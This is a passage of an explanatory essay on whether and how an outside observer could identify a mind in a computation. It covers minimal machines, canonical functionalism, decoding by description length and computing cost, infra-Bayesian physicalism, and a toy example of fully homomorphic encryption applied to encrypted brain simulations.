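If two members of a group had gone to different groups, we would have split the group and checked again. A machine with *N* states needs at most *N* − 1 rounds of splitting, because it can't have more than *N* groups.

The smallest machine is unique only among machines that have exactly one next state for each state and input. If a machine may have several possible next states, there can be several smallest machines with different structures. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) describes other standard forms, such as the minimal xor automaton, so which machine is smallest also depends on which kinds of machine we allow.

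An observer who can't see inside a machine has a harder task, but she can find the same smallest machine with an algorithm called L*. She tries out input strings, proposes a machine that fits the results, and relies on someone else to supply a string for which her proposal fails. She needs this help because a device might behave like a simple parity detector until it receives one particular sequence of 300 bits, and she couldn't tell the two apart without trying that sequence. An outsider who knows the full dynamics doesn't have this problem, because she can work out what the device would do.

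### What the starting state decides

The starting state matters because it determines which states the machine can reach. Suppose a device stores two bits, *m* and *y*, and outputs *y*. When it receives an input *u*, it leaves *m* alone and replaces *y* with

(m and y) xor u.

If *m* is 1, the device reports whether it has received an odd number of 1s. If *m* is 0, it repeats the latest input.

| Input | Output if m starts at 1 and y at 0 | Output if m and y both start at 0 |
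|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

No input changes *m*, so the device has two disconnected halves. Its dynamics cover both, but the theorem keeps only the half in which the device starts. An outsider who knew the dynamics but not the starting state could tell that the device was either a parity detector or a one-bit memory, but not which one.

The same goes for a brain-simulation program that can run scans of different people, since without the starting state the outsider wouldn't know whose mind the program was simulating. The simulated person's experiences may change the scanned wiring, but they won't turn it into someone else's.

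### The canonical functional structure

Kanai and Ma use the smallest machine, which they call the system's *canonical functional structure*, to define what functionalists should mean by "functional organisation". In their example, a lift controller might store "doors open at floor 3, with a request from floor 7" in either of two memory registers. The controller is in the same functional state in both cases if every possible sequence of button presses has the same results.

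Kanai and Ma propose that if functionalism is true, a system's conscious properties depend only on this structure. Two states with the same future must then have the same conscious properties, even if one belongs to a brain and the other to a computer. They don't say which structures are conscious or claim to have proved functionalism.

An observer can rename the merged states but can't regroup them at will, because what the system would do determines which states belong together. This is a good answer to the claim that all functional organisation depends on labels. Bishop and Nasuto accept that causal organisation is independent of observers, but they object that this approach merely moves the abstraction from labels to causal structure, which physically different systems can share. That physically different systems can share it helps an outsider trying to recognise a brain's organisation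 in a computer, but leaves open whether sharing the organisation is enough to share the experience.

### What merging throws away

The four-state parity detector keeps track of the parity of both 0s and 1s, but its output depends only on the 1s. States a and c occur after an even number of 0s, and b and d after an odd number, so merging a with b removes half of what the device computes.

A mind could lose something in the same way. If two experiences could never lead to any difference in behaviour, their states would merge, and a theory based on the smallest machine would have to treat the experiences as the same. An ordinary secret wouldn't be lost, because a person with a secret would behave differently from someone without it in at least some possible situations.

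Very different mechanisms can also count as the same machine under the theorem. A lookup table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs has the same canonical structure as a thinking system with the same behaviour. Kanai and Ma accept this consequence in *Canonical Functionalism* and argue that anyone who denies that the table is conscious must name a relevant property it lacks. Chalmers had already suggested one when he required a system's separate parts to interact in the right way, but merging removes the information about those parts.

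The *unfolding argument* raises the same issue for theories that tie consciousness to feedback. It replaces a network with feedback loops with an unfolded circuit that has none. Kanai and Ma say that the two have the same canonical structure if their complete behaviour matches, though a finite unfolded circuit can match the original only for a limited time.

In their later paper on simulated consciousness, Kanai and Ma decided that behaviour at the boundary leaves out too much. They now merge two states only if the system would respond the same way from either state to every permitted intervention on its internal parts, and every permitted reading of those parts would match. For example, a and b remain separate if an observer may read the parity detector's count of 0s.

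This repair has a drawback too. Kanai and Ma say that the known uniqueness results don't directly apply to the richer structure, and they leave the question open. For a finite machine, we could treat each permitted intervention as an extra input and each internal reading as an extra output, and then apply the original theorem. But to compare a computer with a brain, we would first have to decide which interventions and readings in one correspond to which in the other, and that is much of what the outsider was trying to find out.

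### A machine with no inputs or outputs

A sealed simulation has no agreed inputs or outputs, so the theorem cannot be applied to it. The two-bit counter, which also takes no input, shows how much the recovered machine depends on what counts as output.

| What counts as output | States left after merging |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The right-hand bit | 2 |
| Both bits | 4 |

If nothing counts as output, all four states have the same empty future, so they merge and the counter becomes a machine that does nothing. If both bits count, no states merge and the outsider gets back the machine she started with. A mind in a sealed computer would likewise disappear if she chose no outputs, and if she chose the whole memory, the mind would remain hidden among all the other detail.

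She might prefer to use the simulated person's senses as inputs and muscles as outputs, but she needs a decoding to find them because they exist only as patterns in the computer's memory. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that different interfaces can give different structures, and say that a theory of consciousness must specify the right one.

Because the simulation has no inputs, it has only one possible history from its starting state. If she chooses the computer's whole memory as its output, a recording of that history has the same behaviour. The simulation and the recording are then the same machine according to the theorem, even though they would respond differently if someone changed a memory cell. To tell them apart, she has to count such changes as inputs.

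### Testing the methods on known machines

Full access to a machine's parts may not be enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods neuroscientists then used on brains on a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and traced its wiring, so the researchers could compare their conclusions with how it worked.

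They ran three video games on the chip, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. They could record every transistor and run any experiment. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only one of the games. This doesn't show that those transistors were devoted to that game, because a transistor is a simple switch that other programs could also depend on, although a similar result in a brain might suggest a region devoted to the behaviour.

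Other methods also gave misleading or incomplete results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they weren't specialised for vision. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings. A search for patterns shared by many transistors did find the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed how the chip's parts worked together to carry out instructions.

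*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had made a similar point with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammers and finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. She now knows that the card is necessary for the display, but not how the computer works.

The chip experiment tested a set of methods, and its results are not evidence about what the physical facts leave undecided. An engineer who understood transistors could work out the chip's operation from its wiring, and people had to trace that wiring to build the simulation. The three games also cover very little of what the chip can do, whereas the minimal-machine theorem requires knowing its response to every possible input.

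Researchers have since run other tests in which they know the right answer. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) replaced brain recordings with data from known artificial networks to test whether standard similarity measures would identify the right network. The measures were only sometimes reliable, and their success depended partly on which images the researchers showed the networks.

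*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit was known in full. Starting with information about which neurons were connected, a search program correctly recovered whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory and came close to its true strength. Knowing the wiring evidently helps a great deal, but the wires an outsider can trace in a computer connect transistors. The connections between simulated neurons are data in memory, and she would have to find the neurons before she could use a method like this one.

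### What no general method can decide

Some questions about programs have no general method for answering them. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

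In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) applies this theorem to universes that simulate one another. He represents a universe as a computer and its surroundings, with a rule that gives their state at any later time. One universe simulates another if its computer can start in a state that leads it to produce the other universe's state at any chosen time.

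Wolpert proves that a universe containing a general-purpose computer can simulate any universe whose dynamics are computable. If its own dynamics are computable, it can simulate itself, including the computer running the simulation. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program work with its own description. The people in such a universe would have exact counterparts inside the computer, and Wolpert thinks it is meaningless to ask which are real. An outsider who identified people by their organisation couldn't tell the people from their counterparts.

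Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a universe can simulate another universe or itself. Here he assumes that the computer and its surroundings each have infinitely many possible states. He also suggests that our universe might simulate itself accurately only until some future time, and that we could never rule this out. Rice's theorem doesn't imply that we could never rule it out, because the theorem excludes a method that works for every universe but not a proof about a particular one.

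Rice's theorem is of limited use for identifying minds because it covers what a program computes, not how. Wolpert's definition of simulation similarly requires the computer to produce the right state but not to go through the states in between. If having a mind depended only on the function computed, no algorithm could always tell which programs had one. But if a brain simulation has a mind and a lookup table with the same outputs doesn't, having a mind isn't a property of the function and the theorem doesn't apply.

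A separate argument avoids this restriction. Take any program *P* and build a new program that works as follows:

1. Run *P*.
2. If *P* halts, start a simulation of a brain.

If running *P* doesn't itself produce a mind, the new program simulates a mind only if *P* halts. Anyone with a general method for deciding whether a program will ever simulate a mind could therefore use it to decide whether *P* halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

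Some programs might produce a mind before they halt, but we can restrict *P* to programs that are very unlikely to. For instance, *P* could try combinations of whole numbers in an equation one by one and halt if it finds a solution. No algorithm can decide which of these searches will halt. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970, building on work by Hilary Putnam and others. The argument still works if a mind depends on how a program runs, because when *P* halts, the brain simulation runs in full.

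### Why finite machines are different

These proofs depend on programs that can use unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory. If it has *n* bits and takes no input, it must repeat a state within 2^*n* steps, and from then on it repeats the same loop. The outsider could follow it for that many steps and see everything it would ever do. With an agreed test for recognising a simulated mind, she could then say for certain whether one would ever appear.

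The outsider can avoid much of this work by asking a narrower question, such as whether the machine simulated a mind during the past hour. She can rerun that hour from its starting state and apply the same test, and neither Turing's proof nor the size of the loop prevents this. But she still needs the test, and the minimal-machine theorem supplies one only when she already knows the interface and the structure she is looking for.

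Questions about everything a machine could ever do may still take too much computation to answer, because the loop can be up to 2^*n* steps long. Merging has the same problem, since it is fast only for a machine with few enough states to list. Some machines have shortcuts. For example, we know without running a 300-bit counter that it will reach its highest value. But deciding whether an arbitrary *n*-bit machine will ever reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for problems in that class.

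## Choosing a decoding by its length and computing cost

If a sealed machine has no agreed inputs or outputs, the outsider could still reject decodings that are too long or that take too much computing to apply. Computer scientists have to set a similar limit whenever they say that one problem is a version of another, though Moravec denied that there was a place to set one for decodings.

### A waterfall that plays chess

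In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) discusses the claim that a waterfall can play chess. If the laws of physics are reversible, they take different starting states of the water to different final states. An observer can therefore label each of many starting states with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with a good move in that position, so that the waterfall always plays well under this labelling.

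Putnam's labelling fitted a single history of the rock, but this labelling works for every starting state the observer has labelled. Asking what would have happened from a different starting state is therefore not enough to rule it out.

Aaronson asks how someone would choose a chess move with the waterfall's help. They would need a *reduction*, an efficient method of solving one problem by using answers to another. It would have to turn the chess position into a starting state of the water, wait for the water to fall, and turn the final state into a move. Aaronson thinks any method that could do this would work out the move by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses the waterfall, another plays equally well without it and needs about the same time and memory. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would depend on the detailed physics of waterfalls.

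An observer could cheat by describing the water in a notation that already contains the chess moves. Similarly, anyone can factor 1591 if it is already written as 43 × 37. Aaronson answers that this changes the problem, because describing the water would then require solving chess as well.

Complexity theorists guard against the same trick. If a reduction is allowed polynomial time, then every problem solvable in polynomial time reduces to every other, because the reduction can solve the first problem itself without using the second. They therefore restrict reductions to weaker computers, such as one whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input. Aaronson concludes that it is empty to call two computations equivalent unless someone can show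 the equivalence with a kind of computing too weak to solve either problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adopts the same test.

The test compares problems of growing size, so it is awkward to apply to a single mind. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10^60 steps, but that number is fixed, so technically it is no obstacle. One person's hour of thought also takes a fixed number of steps. Aaronson replies that growth rates have usually been a good guide in practice. To apply the test to a mind, we could consider the task of decoding the person's state after *t* steps, for any *t* and any starting scan. The decoding takes the same time for every *t* with an ordinary computer, but it takes longer as *t* grows with a rock, because the observer has to run the simulation herself.

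### A list of integers

Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, replaces the waterfall with the whole numbers. He matches the first step of any computation to 1, the second to 2, and so on. By Putnam's standard, the numbers then carry out the computation. As with the rock, whoever wrote the matching had to run the computation first, so Manheim concludes that the computation took place in that run, not in the numbers. He doesn't think this rules out every decoding, because the decoding for a working computer can be much simpler than the computation.

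One reader objected that a finished table doesn't move the rock's atoms, so any activity must be in the rock. The reader added that nobody needs to write the table, just as brains were conscious before anyone mapped their states to a computation. Manheim answered that running a computation earlier doesn't put it in the rock. He said the milliseconds his nerve impulses take to reach his fingers don't mean that his fingers are thinking.

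That covers only tables that somebody has written. Aaronson's test also covers unwritten ones, because it compares how difficult two tasks are and doesn't require anyone to perform them or write a decoding down. Decoding the brain may be simple compared with what the brain does, while decoding the rock is as hard as the whole computation.

Manheim also claimed that matching every computation to the integers would require solving the halting problem. He said a finite table can't hold a run that never ends, and leaving such runs out requires knowing which they are. A reader asked why the argument had to cover all programs and not just manageable ones. The reader was right to doubt it, because Putnam's construction covers a fixed stretch of time, and anyone can list a program's first million steps without knowing whether it will ever stop. Manheim's main point doesn't need the halting problem,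 and he says so himself.

Another reader thought "refuting" was too strong, because a rule that excludes some interpretations doesn't tell us which of the others is correct. Manheim partly agreed, though he said he could recognise something that wasn't on fire without being able to define fire. Shagrir's row of gates supports the reader's objection, because both of its decodings are simple enough to pass any reasonable test of how much computing they need.

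### How many bits a decoding takes

The outsider can also rank decodings by length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it and then stops. A very short program can produce a million zeros, whereas a program that produces a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs about a million bits. The length of a decoding is the length of the shortest program that takes a record of the physical states and produces the states of the computation.

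A common way to turn lengths into weights is to give a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^−*L*, the chance of producing it with *L* tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose a computation has 1,000 bits of memory and runs for a million steps. A table that matches a rock's states to the computation's states must list a million states of 1,000 bits each, or 10^9 bits in all. A decoder for a computer running the program might need 10^4 bits, using fixed rules about voltages, memory addresses and file formats.

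| Decoding | Length in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Table for the rock | 1,000,000,000 | 2^−1,000,000,000 |
| Rules for the computer | 10,000 | 2^−10,000 |

The rules outweigh the table by a factor of 2^999,990,000, a number with about 301 million digits.

This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because the table isn't the shortest decoding for the rock. The states in the table follow from one another by a rule, so a shorter decoding can compute them instead of listing them. It needs only the simulation's program, its 1,000-bit starting state, and an instruction to run for as many steps as the rock has been through. If the simulation's program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 11,000 bits, and the computer's advantage falls to 2^1,000.

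For a real person the gap would be much larger. If a brain scan takes 10^15 bits that no program can compress, the rock's decoder has to contain all of them, while the computer's decoder can read them from the machine's memory. But a creature that evolved in a simulated world with simple laws and a simple initial state might have a short description. The two decoders would then differ little in length, but Aaronson's test would still distinguish the rock from a computer, because the rock's decoder has to do all the computing.

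A reader of Manheim's essay suggested another way to compare decodings: divide the length of the shortest program that produces a record of a brain's activity from a record of swirling sand by the length of the shortest program that produces the brain record without any input. The ratio would be close to 0 if the sand carried the computation. The reader expected it to be close to 1, because having the sand record would not make the program much shorter. For the computer with the 10^15-bit scan and the 10^4-bit decoder, the ratio would be about 10^−11.

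The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time, in steps, to its length. If regenerating the rock's table takes 10^12 operations, this adds only about 40 bits. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can find the shortest program for every piece of data. Levin's measure avoids this difficulty because the outsider can abandon a candidate once its running time has pushed its score above that of the best program she has found.

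### When the choice of language matters

The length of a decoding depends on the programming language it is written in. A program written in one language will run in another if we add a translator, so the shortest programs in the two languages can differ in length by at most the length of a translator. If translation in either direction takes 1,000 bits, a decoding that needs a billion bits in one language will still be far longer in the other than a decoding that needs 10,000. But if two decodings need 10,000 and 10,200 bits in one language, the second could be shorter in the other. The AND and OR readings of a gate differ in length by a few bits at most, so we can't use description length to decide which is right.

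Even when the order is safe, the weights are not. A shift of 1,000 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 2^1,000.

Someone could also invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the rock's whole decoding. The translator into any ordinary language would have to include that decoding, so the limit on how much the decoding's length can differ between the two languages would be too loose to help. Most people would call the invented language contrived, probably because interpreting it takes a long program, but they would be measuring that program in a language they already considered natural.

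### Weighing every interpretation

In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik avoids choosing a single decoding by using all of them, each with its own weight. Let *c*ᵢ be the computation that a physical system carries out under interpretation *i*, *V*(*c*ᵢ) its moral value, and *w*ᵢ the weight of the interpretation, with all the weights adding up to 1. The system's value is then

Σᵢ wᵢ V(cᵢ).

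Suppose there are only two interpretations, one of 100 bits and one of 102. If weight halves with each additional bit, the first gets four times as much weight as the second, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first is a mind in pain with a value of −50 and the second has a value of 0, the system's value is −40.

Tomasik would also give less weight to interpretations that rely on unreliable physical steps or that would fail on inputs that never arrived. He doesn't reject the second kind outright, because he shares Bishop's doubt that code that a program never runs could affect what the program feels.

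A machine's behaviour can make one interpretation simpler than another. Tomasik imagines a learning program that takes the same action three times and receives the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, after which it keeps taking the action. It then receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and stops. If these are ordinary binary numbers, the program continued after rewards of 3, 6 and 7 but stopped after larger rewards of 15, 11 and 8, which is hard to explain. Many computers use a code in which a leading 1 marks a negative number. In that code the last three signals are −1, −5 and −8, so the program stopped after negative rewards, as expected of a learning program.

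Tomasik sees two problems with weighting by simplicity. It favours short runs, because even a decoding written as a table is simple when the run is short. It also favours trivial computations. For example, anything that lasts for a while carries out a two-state computation if everything before noon counts as the first state and everything after noon as the second. He suggests that such computations may have so little value that their weight doesn't matter. Otherwise, he says, we may have to accept that simple processes throughout physics matter more in total than people do.

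He also considers treating the interpretation as a hypothesis about what produced the physical system. If *p* is the system's physical history, Bayes' theorem gives

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) P(c, i).

The last term favours simple hypotheses, and the one before it favours those that predict the physical details. But with enough data, the best hypothesis is probably the laws of physics, with each particle representing itself. An outsider who used this method would learn how electrons move in the chips but nothing about a person. To find the person, she has to decide which physical details to ignore, and neither term provides a way to choose them.

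### Finding goals in a grid of cells

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies Bayes' theorem to a narrower question, which is what a thing wants. His physical world is a cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life. Any pattern on a finite set of cells counts as a *structure*. He asks how probable it is that a structure *s* has the goal of maximising *u*, a function that gives a score to every possible history of the grid:

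P(u | s) = P(s | u) P(u) / P(s).

*P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen to put the structure *s* there. *P*(*u*) is higher when the goal *u* has a shorter description. If a structure produces a result that would have happened anyway, that result is only weak evidence of its goal. Disorder increases around almost everything, for example, so a structure that increases disorder probably doesn't have that as its goal.

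Suppose there are only two possible goals. The first takes 4 bits to describe, and an agent with that goal would choose this structure 1% of the time. The second takes 10 bits, and an agent with that goal would choose the structure 32% of the time. Multiplying each probability by the goal's prior weight gives 0.01 × 2^−4 = 0.000625 for the first and 0.32 × 2^−10 = 0.0003125 for the second. The first goal is twice as probable, even though the second fits the structure better.

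Oesterheld then defines a structure's welfare as the average score of the actual history under all possible goals, weighted by these probabilities. Adding up the welfare of every structure at every time gives a total for the world without requiring a list of agents. He expects a meaningless structure to have no effect, because its most probable goal gives every history the same score. One drawback is that a person with one cell missing also counts as a structure, so the total includes a vast number of overlapping versions of each person.

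Oesterheld thinks that a physical world contains only structure, so he doesn't claim to discover true intentions. He accepts that the prior probabilities are subjective and that the result depends on what we mean by rational choice.

His method still needs a decoding in a sealed simulation. A simulated gardener wants flowers, but the flowers in her world are patterns in a computer's memory. To express her goal as a score for physical histories, we need to include a rule for recognising those patterns. The longer that rule is, the lower the prior probability of her goal.

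### Which programs a universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) start from a description of the physical world and derive which programs that world runs. They designed their method for an artificial agent that has to find itself in the world. An agent that describes everything in terms of its own camera can form strange beliefs. If someone throws a towel over the camera, the agent may seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because "every pixel is black" is a simple event from its point of view. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead describes the world from the outside and looks for places where its own program is running.

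To do this, it uses a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform*, which Kosoy explains in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). For a program that outputs 0 or 1, the transform compares what the physical world would be like if the output were 0 with what it would be like if the output were 1. If the world would be the same in both cases, there is no reason to think that it runs the program. If the two cases have no possible physical state in common, the world does run it. If they share some states, the amount of overlap determines the probability that the world runs it.

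*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later essay, gives the example of 7 × 9. If the answer were 42, calculators would display 42, and seven rows of nine objects would contain 42 objects. The physical world would be different, so the computation takes place in it. Since 7 × 9 cannot be 42, the method treats the answer as unknown until something physical depends on it. It represents this ignorance with a set of probability distributions, without ranking them by likelihood. With only one distribution, the test would count nearly every program as running.

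On any ordinary account of physics, a rock's atoms would move the same way whatever the output of a chess program, so the rock doesn't run the program. The transform gives this result without a table of labels. It would presumably count an encrypted computation as running, because a different result would leave different encrypted data in the machine.

The physical description has to specify how the world depends on the outputs of programs, and much of decoding consists of specifying this. Filan asked Kosoy whether someone has to specify these links by hand. She replied that the agent starts with every possible link, favours the simple ones, and narrows them down with evidence. Because the agent favours simple links, the result still depends on description length.

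Kosoy and Appel's theory also does not include the number of copies of a program. Kosoy argues that this number isn't well defined. Two servers running the program in separate rooms seem to run two copies, but it is unclear how many copies run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

The original transform never rules out that every program is running. This is a serious problem for an agent that wants to prevent simulated suffering, because Kosoy's agents judge an action by its worst expected result, which would always be that all the suffering happens anyway. A later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a second version of the transform that starts from the beliefs under which the physical world runs as few computations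 as possible.

### Why ease of decoding should matter

A mind's existence doesn't obviously depend on how hard it is for others to find. A reader called kenko made this objection to the waterfall test in a MetaFilter discussion of Aaronson's paper (2013). Aaronson begins by supposing that someone wants to use the waterfall to choose chess moves. But kenko asked why it should matter how hard a computation's meaning is for observers to work out, if that meaning doesn't depend on them.

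Aaronson calls his test independent of observers. It is, in the sense that the difficulty of turning waterfalls into chess moves is a mathematical fact and doesn't depend on anyone's skill or patience. But an objective fact about a machine, such as its distance from Paris, isn't necessarily relevant to which mind it simulates.

A functionalist can give a better reason to care how much computation a decoding takes. The amount helps her judge whether the mind's organisation is in the machine or in the decoding. The rock's decoding takes a great deal of computation, which is evidence that the organisation is in the decoding and not in the rock. On this view, whether a system has a mind doesn't depend on how easy it is to decode.

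Tomasik would answer kenko differently, because he doesn't think there is a deep fact about whether a system is conscious. He compares minds to tables. A sculptor could carve a table out of any large block, but we don't say that every block contains a table, because some things fit the word far more naturally than others. If he is right, weights based on simplicity express how much we choose to care about something, so someone who cared just as much about minds that are hard to decode wouldn't be making a factual mistake.

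### Weight and key length

Some supporters of description-length weighting propose that a mind running under encryption is conscious, but that its weight falls exponentially with the length of the key. A decoder for encrypted data must include the key, so a 256-bit key makes the decoder 256 bits longer and divides the mind's weight by 2^256, or about 10^77.

The proposal works only if it counts computing time as well as description length. A decoder that doesn't contain the key could try every possible key until one turned the data into a working simulation. That program would be short, and a longer key would hardly lengthen it. But it could take up to 2^256 attempts to find a 256-bit key, which would add about 256 bits under Levin's measure.

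It also makes the mind's weight depend on things outside the computer. Suppose someone writes the key on paper and puts it in a drawer. If the physical record covers the whole room, a decoder can point to the drawer, which might take 40 bits. Burning the paper would make the mind's weight 2^216 times smaller, although the computer would run exactly as before.

Supporters can reply that weight is only a guide to what one should expect and has nothing to do with how the mind feels. Suppose you know that you are in one of two simulations, and that you are about to see a red ball in one and a blue ball in the other. If the two are equally easy to decode, you should give each colour a probability of one half. If the blue simulation needs one extra bit, its weight is half that of the red one, so you should expect red with a probability of two thirds. With ten extra bits, the probability of red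 rises to 99.9%. On this view, a mind that is gradually encrypted does not suddenly stop existing at any point. But this is an advantage only if one already thinks that a mind must become less real as it becomes harder to decode.

The functionalist distrusts the rock's decoding because it contains the person, which is why it is so long. That reason doesn't apply to an encrypted simulation, because a 256-bit key contains nothing about the person. The same simulation encrypted with a different key would produce the same thoughts. And if weight measured how much a mind matters, someone could make a simulation of torture 10^77 times less serious by encrypting it, even though the victim would suffer just as much.

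## Simulations run under encryption

With ordinary encryption, a computer that stores an encrypted brain scan has to decrypt it before simulating the brain, and an outsider could then read the computer's memory. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets the computer run the whole simulation on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read.

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested computing on encrypted data in 1978 but couldn't find a secure scheme. Craig Gentry found one about thirty years later. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, he compares it to a locked glovebox in which a jeweller puts gold and diamonds for workers she distrusts. They can assemble a ring using the gloves, but only she can take it out.

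### A toy scheme

A simple version needs only whole numbers. It comes from van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2009), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, and *Revisiting Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (2023) gives it in a form that is easy to try by hand. A bit *m* becomes the number

c = pq + 2r + m,

where *p* is a secret odd number, *q* is a large random number and *r* is a small random number. To decrypt, divide *c* by *p*, keep the remainder, and check whether it is odd or even:

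m = (c mod p) mod 2.

The remainder is 2*r* + *m*. Since 2*r* is even, the remainder is odd if *m* is 1 and even if *m* is 0. Here is an example with *p* = 101.

| | Number | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted 1 (*q* = 7, *r* = 2) | 712 | 5 | 1 |
| Encrypted 0 (*q* = 4, *r* = 3) | 410 | 6 | 0 |
| Their sum | 1,122 | 11 | 1 |
| Their product | 291,920 | 30 | 0 |

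Adding the encrypted numbers gives the exclusive-or of the two bits, and multiplying them gives AND. A computer can do both without access to *p* or either bit. It can also flip a bit by adding 1. For example, 712 + 1 = 713, which leaves a remainder of 6 and decrypts to 0. These operations are enough to build any logic circuit, including one that simulates a brain.

Because *q* and *r* are random, the same bit has many encryptions. For example, 912 decrypts to 1, just as 712 does. Gentry requires that nobody without the key can feasibly tell whether two encrypted messages have the same content. In an ordinary simulation, the outsider could get useful clues from moments when the brain returns to a similar state, but under encryption those moments look unrelated.

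### Noise and its repair

Cryptographers call the remainder *noise*, and it grows as the computer works. If we multiply 291,920 by 712 again, the noise becomes 30 × 5 = 150. That is more than 101, so the remainder is 49. Because 49 is odd, the result decrypts to 1, but the correct answer is 0, since 0 AND 1 is 0. Noise can also be negative, so Gentry sets the limit at half of *p*.

Real keys are much longer. Gentry's example sizes depend on a security level λ, with λ bits of noise, λ² bits for *p* and λ⁵ bits for *q*. If λ is 128, *p* has 16,384 bits and each encrypted bit takes about four gigabytes. Even then, multiplying more than about 127 encrypted bits produces too much noise to decrypt the result reliably, and a brain simulation needs far longer chains of multiplications.

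Decrypting a bit removes its noise, but the computer doesn't have the secret key. Gentry's solution, called *bootstrapping*, is to give the computer an encrypted copy of the key. The computer then runs the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a new encryption of the same bit with less noise. In the jeweller's workshop, the gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the box inside a new one that holds the old box's key, unlocks the old box there, and continues with the new box's gloves.

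The toy scheme can't quite run its own decryption procedure, because dividing by *p* involves multiplying long numbers. Gentry solves this by publishing a list of numbers, a few of which add up to 1/*p*. Someone who knows which ones they are can replace the long multiplication with a short sum.

### What the machine needs and what it reveals

The scheme uses three keys:

- The *secret key*, here *p*, decrypts.
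- The *public key* lets anyone encrypt. It is a list of encryptions of 0, and the sender adds a random selection of them to her bit.
- The *evaluation key* lets the computer keep computing. It includes the encrypted copy of the secret key, which Gentry counts as part of the public key.

An encrypted simulation would soon break down if someone destroyed the evaluation key, but destroying the secret key would not affect how it runs.

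If only the data is encrypted, an outsider could still see that the machine was running a brain simulator, though not whose brain it was simulating. But Gentry notes that the owner can encrypt the program too, by supplying it as data to a general-purpose program. The outsider could then see how much memory the machine used and how long it ran, but not whether it was simulating a brain or the weather.

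The machine also can't skip work that turns out to be unnecessary, because that would reveal something about the data. Given the instruction "if the input is red, do B; otherwise do C", it must do both B and C and use the encrypted input to select a result. Bishop's thought experiment about deleting code that a robot never runs therefore has no direct counterpart here.

### Why people think it is secure

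Someone who had two exact multiples of *p* could use Euclid's algorithm to find their greatest common divisor. For 707 and 404, this is 101. For the encrypted numbers 712 and 410, it is 2, because the noise means they are no longer exact multiples of 101. Van Dijk and colleagues show that breaking the simple scheme is as hard as recovering a hidden number from near-multiples of it. With numbers as long as Gentry suggests, the known methods for doing this take time that grows essentially exponentially with λ.

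Nobody has proved that a faster method doesn't exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP. Bootstrapping also assumes, without proof, that nobody can feasibly find the few numbers that add up to 1/*p* and that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe.

Many newer schemes rely on the difficulty of a different problem, *learning with errors*, which involves recovering hidden numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. Aaronson has written that a quantum algorithm fully solving this problem would break fully homomorphic encryption, along with much else in cryptography. When people call an encrypted simulation infeasible to read, they mean that no known method can read it.

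### What it costs

In 2011, Gentry and Shai Halevi's implementation took 30 minutes to remove the noise from an encrypted number, a step called bootstrapping, and needed a public key of 2.3 gigabytes. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports bootstrapping 16,384 values together in 4.82 milliseconds on a graphics processor, or about 0.3 microseconds each. It compares this with a result of 8.2 milliseconds for 4,096 values.

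Bootstrapping is still the slowest part. *LibFHE* (2026), which describes a software library for encrypted computing, reports that it took longer than the other operations tested. *FHECore* (2026) proposes adding special circuits to a graphics processor, which would make the chip about 2.4% larger. In simulations, these circuits cut the bootstrapping time per unit of computing capacity left afterwards from 52.3 to 27.3 milliseconds.

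These machines are far too slow to simulate a brain under encryption. Suppose a simulation tracks 10^14 synapses, updates each a thousand times per simulated second, and bootstraps each value once per update. At 0.3 microseconds per value, one graphics processor would need more than 900 years to simulate one second, though the simulated person wouldn't notice the delay. The simulation is still feasible in the technical sense, because encryption multiplies the work for each logic gate by a factor that grows only polynomially with the security level.

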